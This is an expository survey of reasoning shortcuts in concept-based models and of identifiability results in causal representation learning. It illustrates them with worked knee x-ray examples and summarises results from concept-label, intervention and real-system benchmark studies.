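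(1 − C₁) xor (1 − C₂) = C₁ xor C₂

The model therefore predicts Y perfectly while getting both concepts wrong on every input. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, in which the predictions are accurate and obey the rule but the concepts have the wrong meaning.

The combinations (0,0) and (1,1) both give Y = 0, and (0,1) and (1,0) both give Y = 1. An unrestricted extractor can map each of the four true combinations to either of the two with the same Y, so 2⁴ = 16 extractors predict Y perfectly. One is correct and the other 15 are shortcuts. If the extractor has to process the two inputs separately, the only remaining shortcut inverts both concepts. More generally, each group of M concept combinations with the same target multiplies the number of perfect extractors by M^M.

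In a standard driving example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A model can confuse the two with no loss of accuracy, because both mean the car must stop. If the same concepts are reused in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive at pedestrians because the model mistakes them for red lights.

Whether shortcuts exist depends on the rule and the data. The rule Y = 2C₁ + C₂ has none if all four combinations of C₁ and C₂ occur, because each value of Y comes from exactly one combination. For sums of digits, it depends on which sums are in the training set. If the set contains only pictures of 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, an extractor that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right. Adding pictures of 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading.

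A few concept labels can also be enough to choose between readings of the concepts when the target is consistent with more than one. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) does this with one labelled image per digit, which shows what that digit looks like. The method needs images of the same concept to resemble one another more than they resemble images of other concepts. This assumption is reasonable for digits, but less so for a subtle finding on an x-ray.

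If no such labels are available, *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) argues that a model should be uncertain between concepts that are interchangeable given the data. Many concept layers cannot represent this uncertainty. Given an input with C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 0, a suitably uncertain xor model would assign probability 1/2 to (1,0) and 1/2 to the inverted reading (0,1). But a layer that treats its concepts as independent, with one probability for each, can only set both probabilities to 1/2. It then also assigns probability 1/4 each to (0,0) and (1,1), so half of its probability goes to combinations with the wrong Y. Marconato and colleagues describe how to avoid this by training several extractors that disagree about the concepts and averaging them.

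### When the rule is learned too

In a concept bottleneck model, the prediction head learns the rule from data instead of using a fixed one. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) ask when training on the target alone would recover both the concepts and the head, which they call the inference layer.

Let α be the map from the true concept values to the values the model extracts, and β the map from extracted values to the target. Let β* be the true rule. The model has the "intended semantics" if

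α(g) = ψ(P(g)) and β(c) = β*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c)))

where P reorders the concepts and ψ recodes each one separately in a one-to-one way. In words, the extractor may shuffle and recode the concepts, as long as the head undoes this before it applies the true rule. By this definition the doubly inverted xor model is fine, since nobody had assigned names to its units. It only counts as a shortcut when the rule comes with names attached.

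A model that predicts perfectly without the intended semantics has learned a joint reasoning shortcut. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that no such shortcut is possible under four conditions:

- The input determines the true concept values without ambiguity.
- The concept values determine the target without ambiguity.
- Hedging does not pay: if two combinations of concepts lead to different predictions, spreading probability over both never makes the head more confident than it would be with the better of the two. (They call this extremality, and it holds for most of the architectures they test.)
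- The number of deterministic joint shortcuts, which map each combination of concepts to a single combination and each of those to a single prediction, is zero.

Every model that attains the maximum likelihood on unlimited data then has the intended semantics. Most of the difficulty is in the last condition. Xor fails it badly because the extractor can compute C₁ xor C₂ itself, store the answer in the first unit, and leave the second unit at 0. The head then only has to copy the first unit.

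For xor, a head that outputs 0 on m of the four combinations and 1 on the other 4 − m gives perfect predictions with m²(4 − m)² extractors. Summing over all 16 heads gives 4·9 + 6·16 + 4·9 = 168 pairs of extractor and head that predict perfectly. Only 8 of these have the intended semantics (two orderings times four ways of inverting the units), so there are 160 joint shortcuts, compared with 15 when the rule was fixed.

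Bortolotti and colleagues then trained several kinds of model to see whether they learn such shortcuts in practice. The results below are F1 scores (1 is perfect) for a concept bottleneck model without concept labels. The researchers matched units to concepts as well as they could before scoring.

| Task | Target | Concepts | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two handwritten digits | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
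| Whether the sum is odd | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Class of a scene with a few simple objects | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

The first task provably has no joint shortcuts when the model processes the digits separately, and the model learned everything correctly on that task. On the other tasks, it mostly got the target right and the concepts wrong. A different model that was given the true rule for the odd-sum task still had a concept score of only 0.43. Two other models scored 0.80 on a measure of how far a model merges concept values, the score that merging ten digits into two would give. Such merging is expected because only a digit's parity affects whether the sum is odd.

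The experiment most relevant to the label view adds concept labels to the odd-sum task. The training data contained (even, even), (odd, odd) and (odd, even) digit pairs, and the test used (even, odd) pairs. Without concept labels, a model can succeed in training by extracting each digit's parity and subtracting the second from the first, which gives 0, 0 and 1. On an (even, odd) pair, this method gives −1 instead of 1.

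| Concept labels | True concept values paired with targets, to train the head | Target, familiar pairs | Target, new pairs | Head, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| none | all | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| all | none | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| all | all | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

Full concept labels should determine what the units mean here, because the model reads each digit separately and a label for a 7 applies wherever the 7 appears. The labels identified the concepts but did not constrain the head's output for combinations it had never received, and the target score on new pairs was only 0.40. Training the head on true concept values as well raised the target score to 0.97, though the head's own score varied a lot between runs.

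Several alternatives to concept labels failed on the odd-sum task. Bortolotti and colleagues tried a reconstruction loss, a second loss term that encourages the model to use all concept values equally often, and contrastive learning, which trains the model to give altered copies of an image the same concepts and different images different ones. Even combining all three did not improve the concepts or the head, although contrastive learning did reduce the merging of digits. Adding supervision for the head to partial concept labels did not help much either. Concept labels were the only remedy that improved every measure, so the label view is right, at least in these experiments, that labels do something the alternatives do not.

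### Matching a few labels to recovered variables

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues warn that letting a network find the variables first and naming them afterwards fails unless each unit already tracks one concept. If an extractor has merged 3s and 5s, for example, renaming its units will not separate them.

Fokkema and colleagues start from a case where that condition holds. They assume that some method has already recovered the causal variables from unlabelled data and that the human concepts are the same variables, in both cases up to reordering and one-to-one rescaling. Each concept Cᵢ then depends on exactly one learned variable Mⱼ, and the labels are needed only to determine which one and how to rescale it.

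Their method expands every Mⱼ into p features, written φ(Mⱼ), such as the pieces of a flexible curve. It then predicts the concept from the features of all d learned variables at once, by choosing coefficients that minimise

(1/n)·‖Cᵢ − Σⱼ φ(Mⱼ)·βʲ‖² + λ·√p·Σⱼ ‖βʲ‖

where n is the number of labelled examples and βʲ is the group of coefficients belonging to Mⱼ. The penalty is known as the group lasso. Because it adds up the lengths of the groups without squaring them, it tends to set whole groups to exactly zero. The variable with the largest remaining group is the best candidate, and a final step assigns variables to concepts so that no variable is used twice.

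In the earlier layer, Z₁ = 3 × spur and Z₂ = −(joint space). If three patients have joint spaces of 4, 2 and 5 mm, their Z₂ values are −4, −2 and −5. As long as the spurs don't follow the same pattern, the method gives Z₁ a coefficient near zero and Z₂ a coefficient near −1, which shows that Z₂ represents joint space with its sign reversed.

The linear version has a proven guarantee for a finite number of labels. It assumes that the features are standardised, that the label noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and that different learned variables are nearly uncorrelated. For some number a > 1 and p features per variable, the correlation must be at most 1/(14a) between matching features of two variables, and at most 1/(14ap) between any two of their features. With one feature per variable, the correlation must be below about 0.07.

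Now let δ be the acceptable probability of a mistake, and set c = 1 + 24/(7(a − 1)). With a suitable λ, the coefficients for each concept are within E of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ/d, if

n ≥ 64·c²·σ²·(p + √(8p·log(d/δ)) + 8·log(d/δ)) / E²

If E is less than half the size of the true coefficients for every concept, the entire matching is correct with probability at least 1 − δ.

For example, the formula gives about 2,500 labelled examples for ten variables with one feature each, when a = 2, σ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and the true coefficients have size 1 (so E is about 0.5). Twenty variables would need about 2,800, because the number of variables enters the formula only through a logarithm. Halving E would quadruple the number of examples needed.

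The experiments needed far fewer labels. One of them used synthetic time series with ten causal variables and compared DMS-VAE, which recovered the variables fairly well, with iVAE, which recovered them poorly. The matching error is the share of variables that the linear estimator matched wrongly. R² is the share of a true variable's variation that its matched variable predicts, and a negative value means the prediction is worse than guessing the average. The figures are averages over 50 runs.

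| Labelled examples | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMS-VAE, matching error | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| iVAE, matching error | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| DMS-VAE, R² | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| iVAE, R² | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Twenty labelled examples is very few, but the bottom row matters more for concept layers than the falling matching error above it. Fokkema and colleagues took the "correct" matching from correlations on test data, so an error of 0.02 means that the method nearly always found the learned variable that best fits each true one. More labels made this matching more reliable but did not improve the learned variables, and for iVAE the best fit still predicts only 27% of the variation.

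The correlation limit is also a problem for the knee, where narrowing and spurs usually occur together. Fokkema and colleagues got good results in simulations with correlations well above the limit, so the limit is probably much stricter than necessary. But if the correlation is perfect, no number of labels can show which variable is which. The hospital would therefore need some labelled x-rays that show one feature without the other, though it might not need many.

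### The same meaning with different causes

So far "the right concept" has meant a variable that helped to produce the image. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, argue that explanations have to match the concepts of the person reading them, which may not be the variables that produced the image. For example, most people judge whether an apple is ripe by its redness, but its appearance is produced by biological processes that few people could name. A doctor and a patient may also use the same word for different things. So labels from a general database can be correct by somebody's standard and still mislead the person using the model.

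Their definition of alignment imagines a person with a set of knobs, one for each concept, who watches the machine's units while turning them. The person can transfer the names of the knobs to the units if each unit has the form

Mⱼ = μⱼ(G_π(j), Nⱼ)

where G_π(j) is a single human concept and Nⱼ is independent noise. The definition makes two demands. While that concept stays fixed, changing the others must not affect the unit. And as the concept increases, the unit's average value must always go up or always go down.

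Alignment requires a consistent direction, so it is stricter than the one-to-one rescaling that most identifiability theorems allow. Suppose a unit takes the values 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4 for joint spaces of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 mm. The unit depends only on the joint space, and a lookup table would recover every measurement. But a radiologist who sees the unit rise from 2 to 3 could hardly guess that the joint space has shrunk from 4 mm to 1 mm. Marconato, Passerini and Teso also allow the machine to use a block of units for a block of related concepts, such as polar coordinates for a position, if a person can follow the translation. They don't require perfect alignment, since people manage to communicate with slightly different meanings.

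Good labels encourage alignment but do not ensure it, partly because of leakage. Even with full alignment, a machine can be wrong about the effects of an intervention. For example, a person knows that heating a piece of metal changes its colour. A machine might have one unit aligned with temperature and another aligned with colour, but no causal arrow between them. If somebody heats the metal, both units change, because the metal's colour has changed and the machine detects it. If somebody edits the temperature unit inside the machine instead, the colour unit does not change. The machine therefore predicts, wrongly, that heating the metal has no effect on its colour, even though both units refer to the right things.

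Adding an arrow between the units would not be enough either, because perfect labels do not determine its direction. Suppose half of all patients have narrowing, half have spurs, and 90% have both or neither. At least two causal models fit these figures exactly. In one, narrowing arises at random and spurs follow it 90% of the time. In the other, spurs arise at random and narrowing follows them at the same rate.

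| | Narrowing causes spurs | Spurs cause narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with both | 45% | 45% |
| Patients with neither | 45% | 45% |
| Patients with narrowing only | 5% | 5% |
| Patients with spurs only | 5% | 5% |
| Patients with spurs under do(narrowing = 0) | 10% | 50% |

All four combinations occur here, so with clear images and unlimited labels, a flexible extractor would learn exactly what "narrowing" and "spurs" refer to. The labels and the trained units would be the same in both cases. A defender of the label view can accept this, since the view concerns only reference. But a patient who asks whether treating the narrowing would prevent spurs needs to know the causal role of narrowing, and the hospital needs a different kind of data to determine that.

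## Recovering causal variables from changes in the data

We cannot tell from labels whether narrowing causes spurs or spurs cause narrowing, but we sometimes can from x-rays taken before and after a change in one of the mechanisms. The recovery view builds on this and counts a concept as a causal variable if it matches a hidden variable that the data determine, whether or not anyone has a name for that variable.

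Recovering variables from changes in the data is attractive because it doesn't rely on labels, which record how people divide a knee into concepts and may divide it badly. Suppose a new drug changes how fast cartilage wears and has no other direct effect. The x-rays of treated and untreated patients will then differ because of a single variable, and two research groups with different vocabularies should both find it. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) describes its targets as "causally autonomous" variables, meaning that someone could intervene on each one separately. Older methods looked for statistically independent variables, but things that people consider distinct are often statistically dependent. For example, a sink and a mirror are different things, but they often appear together in photographs.

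### Why ordinary x-rays are not enough

Suppose the hospital has an unlimited supply of ordinary x-rays X, which an unknown mixing function f produces from hidden variables Z. Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026), in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, give a very short argument that this can't determine Z without further assumptions. Take any one-to-one function ξ of the hidden variables. Then

X = f(Z) = (f ∘ ξ⁻¹)(ξ(Z))

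so the variables ξ(Z), with a suitably adjusted mixing function, give exactly the same images.

Assuming that the hidden variables are independent doesn't help much. Researchers call this setting nonlinear independent component analysis, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that the variables remain undetermined even under this assumption. The earlier trick of replacing two standard normals with their scaled sum and difference also works for other continuous distributions, if we first convert each variable to the standard normal value at the same percentile and then convert the results back.

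A patient at the 84th percentile on both original variables ends up at about the 92nd percentile on one new variable and the 50th on the other. Each new variable mixes both originals, but the new variables are independent of each other, have the right distributions, and fit every image. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result for the unsupervised disentanglement methods popular at the time. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found no reliable way to pick out the good ones without labels.

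When the hidden variables cause one another, a model with no causal arrows between them can also fit the data. If spur size equals narrowing plus independent noise, then narrowing and the noise together contain the same information as narrowing and spur size. A model can therefore use narrowing and the noise as its hidden variables, with a mixing function that first adds them to get spur size. This model produces the same x-rays, though neither of its hidden variables causes the other.

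Non-Gaussian noise can reveal the direction of a causal effect if researchers measure the variables directly. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) explains that linearly regressing the effect on the cause leaves a residual that is independent of the cause. The reverse regression leaves a residual that is uncorrelated with its predictor but still depends on it, unless the noise is Gaussian. With images, the causal effect can be treated as part of the unknown mixing function, so even perfect recovery of the independent noise terms does not show which sums of them are the causal variables.

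### Two variables and four changes

Most of the theory uses several data sets, called environments, that share a mixing function but differ in some mechanism of the hidden variables. For the knee, one environment might be untreated patients and another patients on a particular drug.

Let Z₁ be the severity of narrowing and Z₂ the size of the spurs, both measured from their averages, and suppose that

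- Z₁ := N₁
- Z₂ := Z₁ + N₂

where N₁ and N₂ are independent normal noise terms with variance 1. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that an x-ray consists of just two numbers, X₁ = Z₁ + Z₂ and X₂ = Z₂. The hospital sees X₁ and X₂ but does not know these formulas, only that they are linear.

The log density of normal data is a constant minus half of a quadratic expression Q, whose coefficients make up the inverse covariance matrix. For untreated patients, the hospital can estimate

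Q = 2X₁² − 6X₁X₂ + 5X₂²

In terms of the hidden variables, this is Z₁² + (Z₂ − Z₁)², with one square for each mechanism. Now suppose that something raises the variance of N₁ from 1 to 4. The hospital's new estimate is

Q′ = 1.25X₁² − 4.5X₁X₂ + 4.25X₂²

and subtracting the old one gives

Q′ − Q = −0.75(X₁ − X₂)²

The result is a multiple of a single square, (X₁ − X₂)², which is called a rank-one change. Since X₁ − X₂ equals Z₁, the hospital has found narrowing (up to its scale and sign) without any labels. This works because the mechanism for spurs did not change, so its square cancelled.

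The same subtraction for other changes gives:

| Change | Q′ − Q in terms of the hidden variables | What the hospital can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of N₁ rises from 1 to 4 | −0.75·Z₁² | Narrowing |
| Variance of N₂ falls from 1 to 1/4 | 3(Z₂ − Z₁)² | Spurs minus narrowing |
| Perfect intervention: Z₂ becomes fresh noise of variance 1 | Z₂² − (Z₂ − Z₁)² | Spurs, once it knows narrowing |
| Soft intervention: Z₂ := ½Z₁ + N₂ | (Z₂ − ½Z₁)² − (Z₂ − Z₁)² | Spurs plus an unknown multiple of narrowing |

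In the second row, only the spurs mechanism has changed, but the data point to Z₂ − Z₁, the part of the spurs that narrowing does not account for. If the hospital observes only the first two changes, it will recover narrowing and this leftover part. The two are independent in all three environments, so the hospital will conclude that neither causes the other, and more data of the same kind will not contradict that conclusion.

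The perfect intervention fixes this. The same expression can be written as a difference of two squares in many ways, so that form alone does not identify Z₂. But the hospital already knows Z₁ from the first change. In the new environment, narrowing does not influence spurs, and the only combinations of X₁ and X₂ uncorrelated with Z₁ there are multiples of Z₂.

The soft intervention halves the effect of narrowing on spurs. The two squares still show that narrowing affects the other variable, but the hospital cannot tell which variable that is. Define W = Z₂ − ½Z₁. Among untreated patients, W equals ½Z₁ + N₂. Among treated patients, it equals N₂. So if we describe the knee by narrowing and W, the same treatment is a perfect intervention on W. A hospital that wrongly assumed its treatment removed the effect of narrowing on spurs would recover W and call it "spurs". For a patient with narrowing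 2 and spurs 3, it would report a spur size of 2.

I think this is the most important weakness of the recovery view, since the data are the same in both descriptions. The choice of Z₂ over W rests on the assumption that the intervention was perfect, and the hospital can only get that assumption from knowledge of the treatment.

### One intervention for each variable

Squires and colleagues prove the general version for any number d of hidden variables, with linear mechanisms and a linear mixing function. They assume one environment without interventions and others that each change the mechanism of one variable. The resulting change in the inverse covariance matrix has rank one if that variable has no causes among the other hidden variables, and rank two if it has some. They have to exclude interventions that change only the noise variance of a variable with causes, because those also produce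 a rank-one change, as in the second row above.

If each variable is the target of one perfect intervention, the data determine the graph and the variables, up to the variables' order and scale. With soft interventions, the data determine only which variables are ancestors of which others. In the worst case, d variables require d interventions. If no intervention targets one of the variables, different models can fit the data equally well. Squires and colleagues give a numerical example of two such models, one with an arrow and the other with none.

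They suggest cell biology as an application, where each environment would be a drug-like molecule that alters one process in the cell. They do not expect every molecule to be that selective, but researchers could choose the ones that are.

Real images are not linear functions of anything a doctor would care about, so the next step was to let the mixing function be nonlinear. Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, allow any smooth function that gives different images for different hidden values. They keep linear mechanisms and Gaussian noise for the hidden variables. Their proof compares the probability of an image in two environments. In the knee example, the log of that ratio for the first change is

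ln p′(x) − ln p(x) = (3/8)·Z₁² − ln 2

The mixing function, however complicated, stretches and squeezes probabilities in the same way in both environments, so its effect cancels in the ratio of their probability densities. A classifier trained to tell treated from untreated x-rays in effect estimates this ratio, and Buchholz and colleagues base a learning method on this idea. The ratios determine the hidden variables up to a linear transformation, so the linear argument then applies.

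As before, one perfect intervention on each variable identifies the variables up to order and scale, while soft interventions reveal only which variables are ancestors of which. The hospital does not need to know which variable each intervention targeted.

*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023), by von Kügelgen and colleagues, drops the linear and Gaussian assumptions too. With two hidden variables, one perfect intervention on each is enough to identify them, provided the distributions aren't finely tuned to match. With more variables, the proof requires two different perfect interventions on each. The learned variables may be any one-to-one rescaling of the true ones, so a nonlinear scale for narrowing would be as acceptable as millimetres.

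However, researchers have to know which environments share a target. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), a survey, calls such data sets paired and cites cell measurements as a case where researchers cannot always get them. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for interventions on single variables, knowing which ones share a target is equivalent to knowing all the targets, apart from the names of the variables. This is a demanding requirement because the variables themselves have not yet been found.

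Pairs of individual images are even more informative. Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) prove in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* that images of the same case before and after a random intervention are enough to recover the variables and the graph, even if the intervention is unknown. For example, if a perfect intervention replaces a patient's spurs, narrowing stays the same, so a unit that tracks only narrowing gives the same value for both images, while any unit that mixes in spurs will change.

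But the two images must share all their noise except that of the variable the intervention targets. This makes the second image a counterfactual, which is easy to produce in a simulator or with a robot arm but hard in a patient. For example, a second knee x-ray taken a year after treatment would also reflect a year of aging.

### Changes that affect several variables

Treatments that change exactly one mechanism are also hard to find. *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2023) lets each environment change several mechanisms at once. For linear models, it shows that the data can still determine the whole graph, but some variables remain mixed with some of their causes. It also proves that this mixing is essentially unavoidable in its setting.

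Ng and colleagues define the ambiguity in terms of "surrounding parents". A surrounding parent of a variable is a direct cause of it that also directly causes everything the variable directly affects. If narrowing causes spurs and spurs cause none of the other variables, narrowing is a surrounding parent of spurs, and the hospital can recover spurs only up to an unknown amount of narrowing mixed in. This is the same ambiguity as in the soft intervention above. If spurs instead cause stiffness, and narrowing affects stiffness only through spurs, then replacing spurs with W would require an extra arrow from narrowing to stiffness. Once the data have ruled out that arrow, they determine spurs as well.

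Ng and colleagues reach this result without assuming linear mixing, perfect interventions, single targets or known targets. They do assume that each hidden variable is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise. The direction of the arrows comes from the curvature of the log density. If spurs are an effect with no effects of their own, they appear in only one term,

−(Z₂ − f(Z₁))² / (2σ²)

and the second derivative with respect to Z₂ is −1/σ² everywhere. Narrowing also appears inside f, so if f is curved, the second derivative with respect to narrowing usually varies from patient to patient. This identifies spurs as the last variable in the chain, and the argument then continues with the rest.

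Even for two causally related variables, these conditions require at least eight environments, which must differ enough that none of the relevant derivatives is redundant. The linear example above would not qualify at all because its third derivatives are zero.

Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) ask in *Beyond identifiability* how few environments are enough. The requirement of d interventions applies when each intervention has a single target. If an environment can have several targets, a linear model needs only about log d environments, even when the targets are unknown. For every pair of variables, one environment must target the first but not the second, and another must target the second but not the first.

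Four environments are enough to isolate six variables in this way if each variable is a target in a different pair of environments. In this model an intervention holds its targets constant, so they contribute no variation to the images. A variable that is a target in environments 1 and 2 is the only one that varies in both environments 3 and 4, so the variation common to those two isolates it. Nine environments would be enough for 112 variables, the number of concepts in the bird dataset, if each variable were a target in a different set of four. With only one target per environment, 112 environments would be needed.

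Lee and colleagues also need ordinary data under two noise settings, and the ratio of a variable's noise variances between the two settings must be different for each variable. Their result seems most useful for experiments on cells, where biologists can disable several genes at once and hold a variable at least approximately constant. It is much less relevant to x-rays because it assumes linear mixing.

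### Discrete variables

One of the 2026 results needs no interventions. Zhang and colleagues assume that the hidden variables are discrete, for instance that each skill a school test measures is either present or absent. The only way to recode a yes-or-no variable is to swap its two values, so the stretching and rotating that make continuous variables hard to recover are impossible.

Some scrambling is still possible, such as replacing the second variable by "exactly one of the two is present". Zhang and colleagues rule this out with further conditions. One is that each observed variable depends directly on only some of the hidden ones, as when a maths question tests fractions but not geometry. Another is that the observed variables are independent of one another once we know the hidden ones. Under these and some technical conditions, ordinary data determine the hidden variables up to relabelling,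 except for a negligible set of parameter values.

This is plausible for test questions, but less so for the pixels of an x-ray, which vary together for many reasons besides ten clinical concepts. Zhang and colleagues' procedure also identifies the graph only up to a Markov equivalence class, a set of graphs that imply the same conditional independences. Both directions of the arrow between narrowing and spurs belong to the same class, so this method can't determine the direction, and neither can labels.

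The table lists the main results, all of which assume that the mixing function stays the same across environments. "Order and scale" means that only the order and scale of the variables remain undetermined.

| Result | Hidden variables | Mixing | Data | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | Ordinary data and one perfect intervention per variable | Order and scale |
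| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear, Gaussian | Nonlinear | Same | Order and scale |
| Both of the above, with soft interventions | As above | As above | One soft intervention per variable | Everything except ancestor relations |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | General | Nonlinear | Two perfect interventions per variable, known to share a target | Order and one-to-one rescaling |
| Brehmer and colleagues | General | Nonlinear | Images of each case before and after an unknown intervention | Order and one-to-one rescaling |
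| Jin and Syrgkanis | Linear | Linear | Varied environments with any number of targets | Mixing with surrounding parents |
| Ng and colleagues | Curved effects, additive Gaussian noise | Nonlinear | Many varied environments with any number of targets | Rescaling and mixing with surrounding parents |
| Lee and colleagues | Linear | Linear | About log d environments that hold several variables constant | Order and scale |
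| Zhang and colleagues | Discrete | Each observed variable depends on few hidden ones | Ordinary data | Order and the direction of some arrows |

### Conditions that nobody has observed

People often want a causal model in order to predict what happens under a new treatment. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, study when a model that is right about the observed conditions must also be right about others. Their models have four stages:

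A → Λ → C → X

The attribute A is the condition, such as a treatment. It sets a modulator Λ, which determines the distribution of the hidden concepts C, and the concepts produce the observed features X. All models under comparison use the same rule to map modulators to distributions of concepts. Many earlier settings fit this description, including those of Squires, Buchholz, von Kügelgen and their colleagues.

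The central quantity is the attribute potential,

log p(c | a) − log p(c | a₀)

which measures how much more or less common a combination of concepts c becomes when the condition changes from a₀ to a. It is the same kind of ratio that Buchholz and colleagues use. Under some technical conditions, Yi and colleagues prove that if two models agree on the images in every observed condition, then some one-to-one transformation of the hidden concepts turns one model into the other and preserves all the observed potentials. Identifiability then comes down to asking which transformations can do that. The two models also agree on a new condition exactly when the same transformation preserves the potential there.

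We can apply this to the knee. Suppose the hospital has data on untreated patients, on patients with the first change (more variable narrowing) and on patients with the second (less noise in the spurs). The two potentials are

- first change: (3/8)·Z₁² − ln 2
- second change: −(3/2)·(Z₂ − Z₁)² + ln 2

Suppose some patients undergo both changes. If the two mechanisms change independently, the potential for these patients is the sum of the potentials for the two changes. Any model of this kind that matches the three observed environments will therefore also match the fourth.

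That includes the wrong model, in which the hidden variables are narrowing and Z₂ − Z₁ and there is no arrow. It perfectly predicts the x-rays of patients with both changes. But the two models predict different results for a perfect intervention on their second variable. For a patient with narrowing 2, the true model predicts an average spur size of 0 after the intervention. The wrong model predicts 2, because in that model the intervention replaces only Z₂ − Z₁, and narrowing is still added to it. So success on new combinations of familiar changes is weak evidence that a model has found the right variables.

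One technical requirement is that every combination of concept values remains possible in every condition. This rules out interventions such as do(J = 0), which fix a variable to a single value, so users who want to set a concept to "absent" could only make its presence very unlikely.

### A test on a real optical system

Most of these theorems describe what unlimited data would determine. Researchers have explored how to estimate the variables from a finite sample much less, as Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei (2026) point out in *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations*. Their estimator handles noisy measurements, but it requires a linear mixing function and assumes that the causal graph and intervention targets are known. Lee and colleagues found only one earlier method with error bounds for a setting like theirs. That method's error shrinks with the fourth root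 of the sample size, so halving the error takes sixteen times as much data.

Researchers have also tested most methods on synthetic data that they generated to fit their own assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) describes a harder test using a light tunnel, a closed chamber with a coloured light source at one end, a camera at the other, and two rotating polarisers in between. The tunnel also contains sensors for light, electric current and the polarisers' angles. *The Causal Chambers* (2024), which introduced the device, lists 41 variables besides the images, 32 of which an experimenter can set.

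The hidden variables in the test were five of these settings: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two polarisers. A computer drew their values from a causal model that the researchers had written, and the tunnel turned them into images and sensor readings. The researchers therefore knew the true values of the hidden variables for every image.

Brightness is roughly proportional to the light settings, except in the middle of the image, which is overexposed. The polarisers dim the light by a factor that depends on cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are their angles. That factor gives only the difference between the angles, but reflections at the edge of the image reveal each angle separately. An ordinary network trained with the true settings as labels could recover all five from new images, so the images contained the information needed to recover them.

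Gamella and colleagues also built a simulator that produces nearly the same images without any noise. If a method works on the simulated images but fails on the real ones, the failure probably has to do with the real mixing process.

They tested three methods. The first, by Buchholz and colleagues, used 10,000 images from each of six environments. The second, CITRIS, learns from sequences with random interventions and from labels identifying the variable each intervention targeted.

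| Method | Score | Ideal | Simulated images | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchholz and colleagues | Average correlation between learned and true variables | 1 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Errors in the causal graph | 0 | 2.0 | 7.6 |
| CITRIS | Share of a variable's variation that its own units predict | 1 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| CITRIS | Largest share that units for another variable predict | 0 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

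Buchholz and colleagues' method did fairly well in the simulator but failed on the real images, where five training runs gave very different graphs. Five variables form only ten pairs, so 7.6 errors is a very poor score. Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure to noise. Buchholz and colleagues note that their theory extends to images with added independent noise, but the tunnel's noise is different. The light source flickers 2,000 times a second, and the angles of the polarisers affect how much of that flicker reaches the camera.

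CITRIS also failed in the simulator, where the real mixing process can't be the cause. Gamella and colleagues left out a step that the original study used to choose among trained models, because it requires the true variables. That was reasonable, since nobody would have those variables in practice, but it made the test harder than the original one.

The third method, from a 2024 paper by Yao and colleagues, looks for what two kinds of measurement have in common. For example, the images depend on all five settings, while the current and the first light sensors depend only on the three lights, so comparing the two should recover the lights. This worked, even though different light settings can produce similar sensor readings, which violates one of the method's assumptions. The method failed on both real and simulated data when the images were compared with the sensor for one polariser, which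 should have been easier because that sensor measures the angle almost directly. The part of the network that processed the sensor reading learned to pass it on, but the part that processed the images did not learn to extract the angle.

The test undermines the inference from a proved theorem to the claim that a particular trained network's units are the causal variables, but it does not refute the theorems. A theorem about unlimited data and perfect optimisation can be true even if every available program fails. Gamella and colleagues searched widely over training settings, reproduced the original synthetic experiments and asked the methods' inventors for help, but they could not rule out that another architecture or more data would have changed the results for CITRIS and the multiview method.

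Some of the original wording was also too strong. In the conference abstract, Gamella and colleagues wrote that the methods "are expected to work" on the system and that all of them failed to recover the causal factors. After discussions with Francesco Locatello and others, they clarified that different settings do produce different images and corrected a statement about one of the scores. In the revised abstract, they write that the system satisfies the "basic problem setup" and that the methods fail to recover the factors "consistently".

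Yao and colleagues, including Locatello, argue that the usual scores can be misleading when the hidden variables cause one another. Their criticism mainly concerns high scores, since a unit that tracks narrowing will also predict spurs quite well. It gives little reason to think that an average correlation of 0.29 understates how well the variables were recovered.

Other researchers have responded with better simulations, such as those in *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which are meant as a compromise between realistic data, whose true variables are unknown, and simple synthetic data with known variables. Li and colleagues used this benchmark to compare training tasks such as reconstructing an image, filling in missing parts and matching different versions of the same image. They found that the benefit of adding causal constraints depended strongly on the task. This fits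 the puzzling result with the polarisers, where the images contained the information but the training task did not get the network to extract it.

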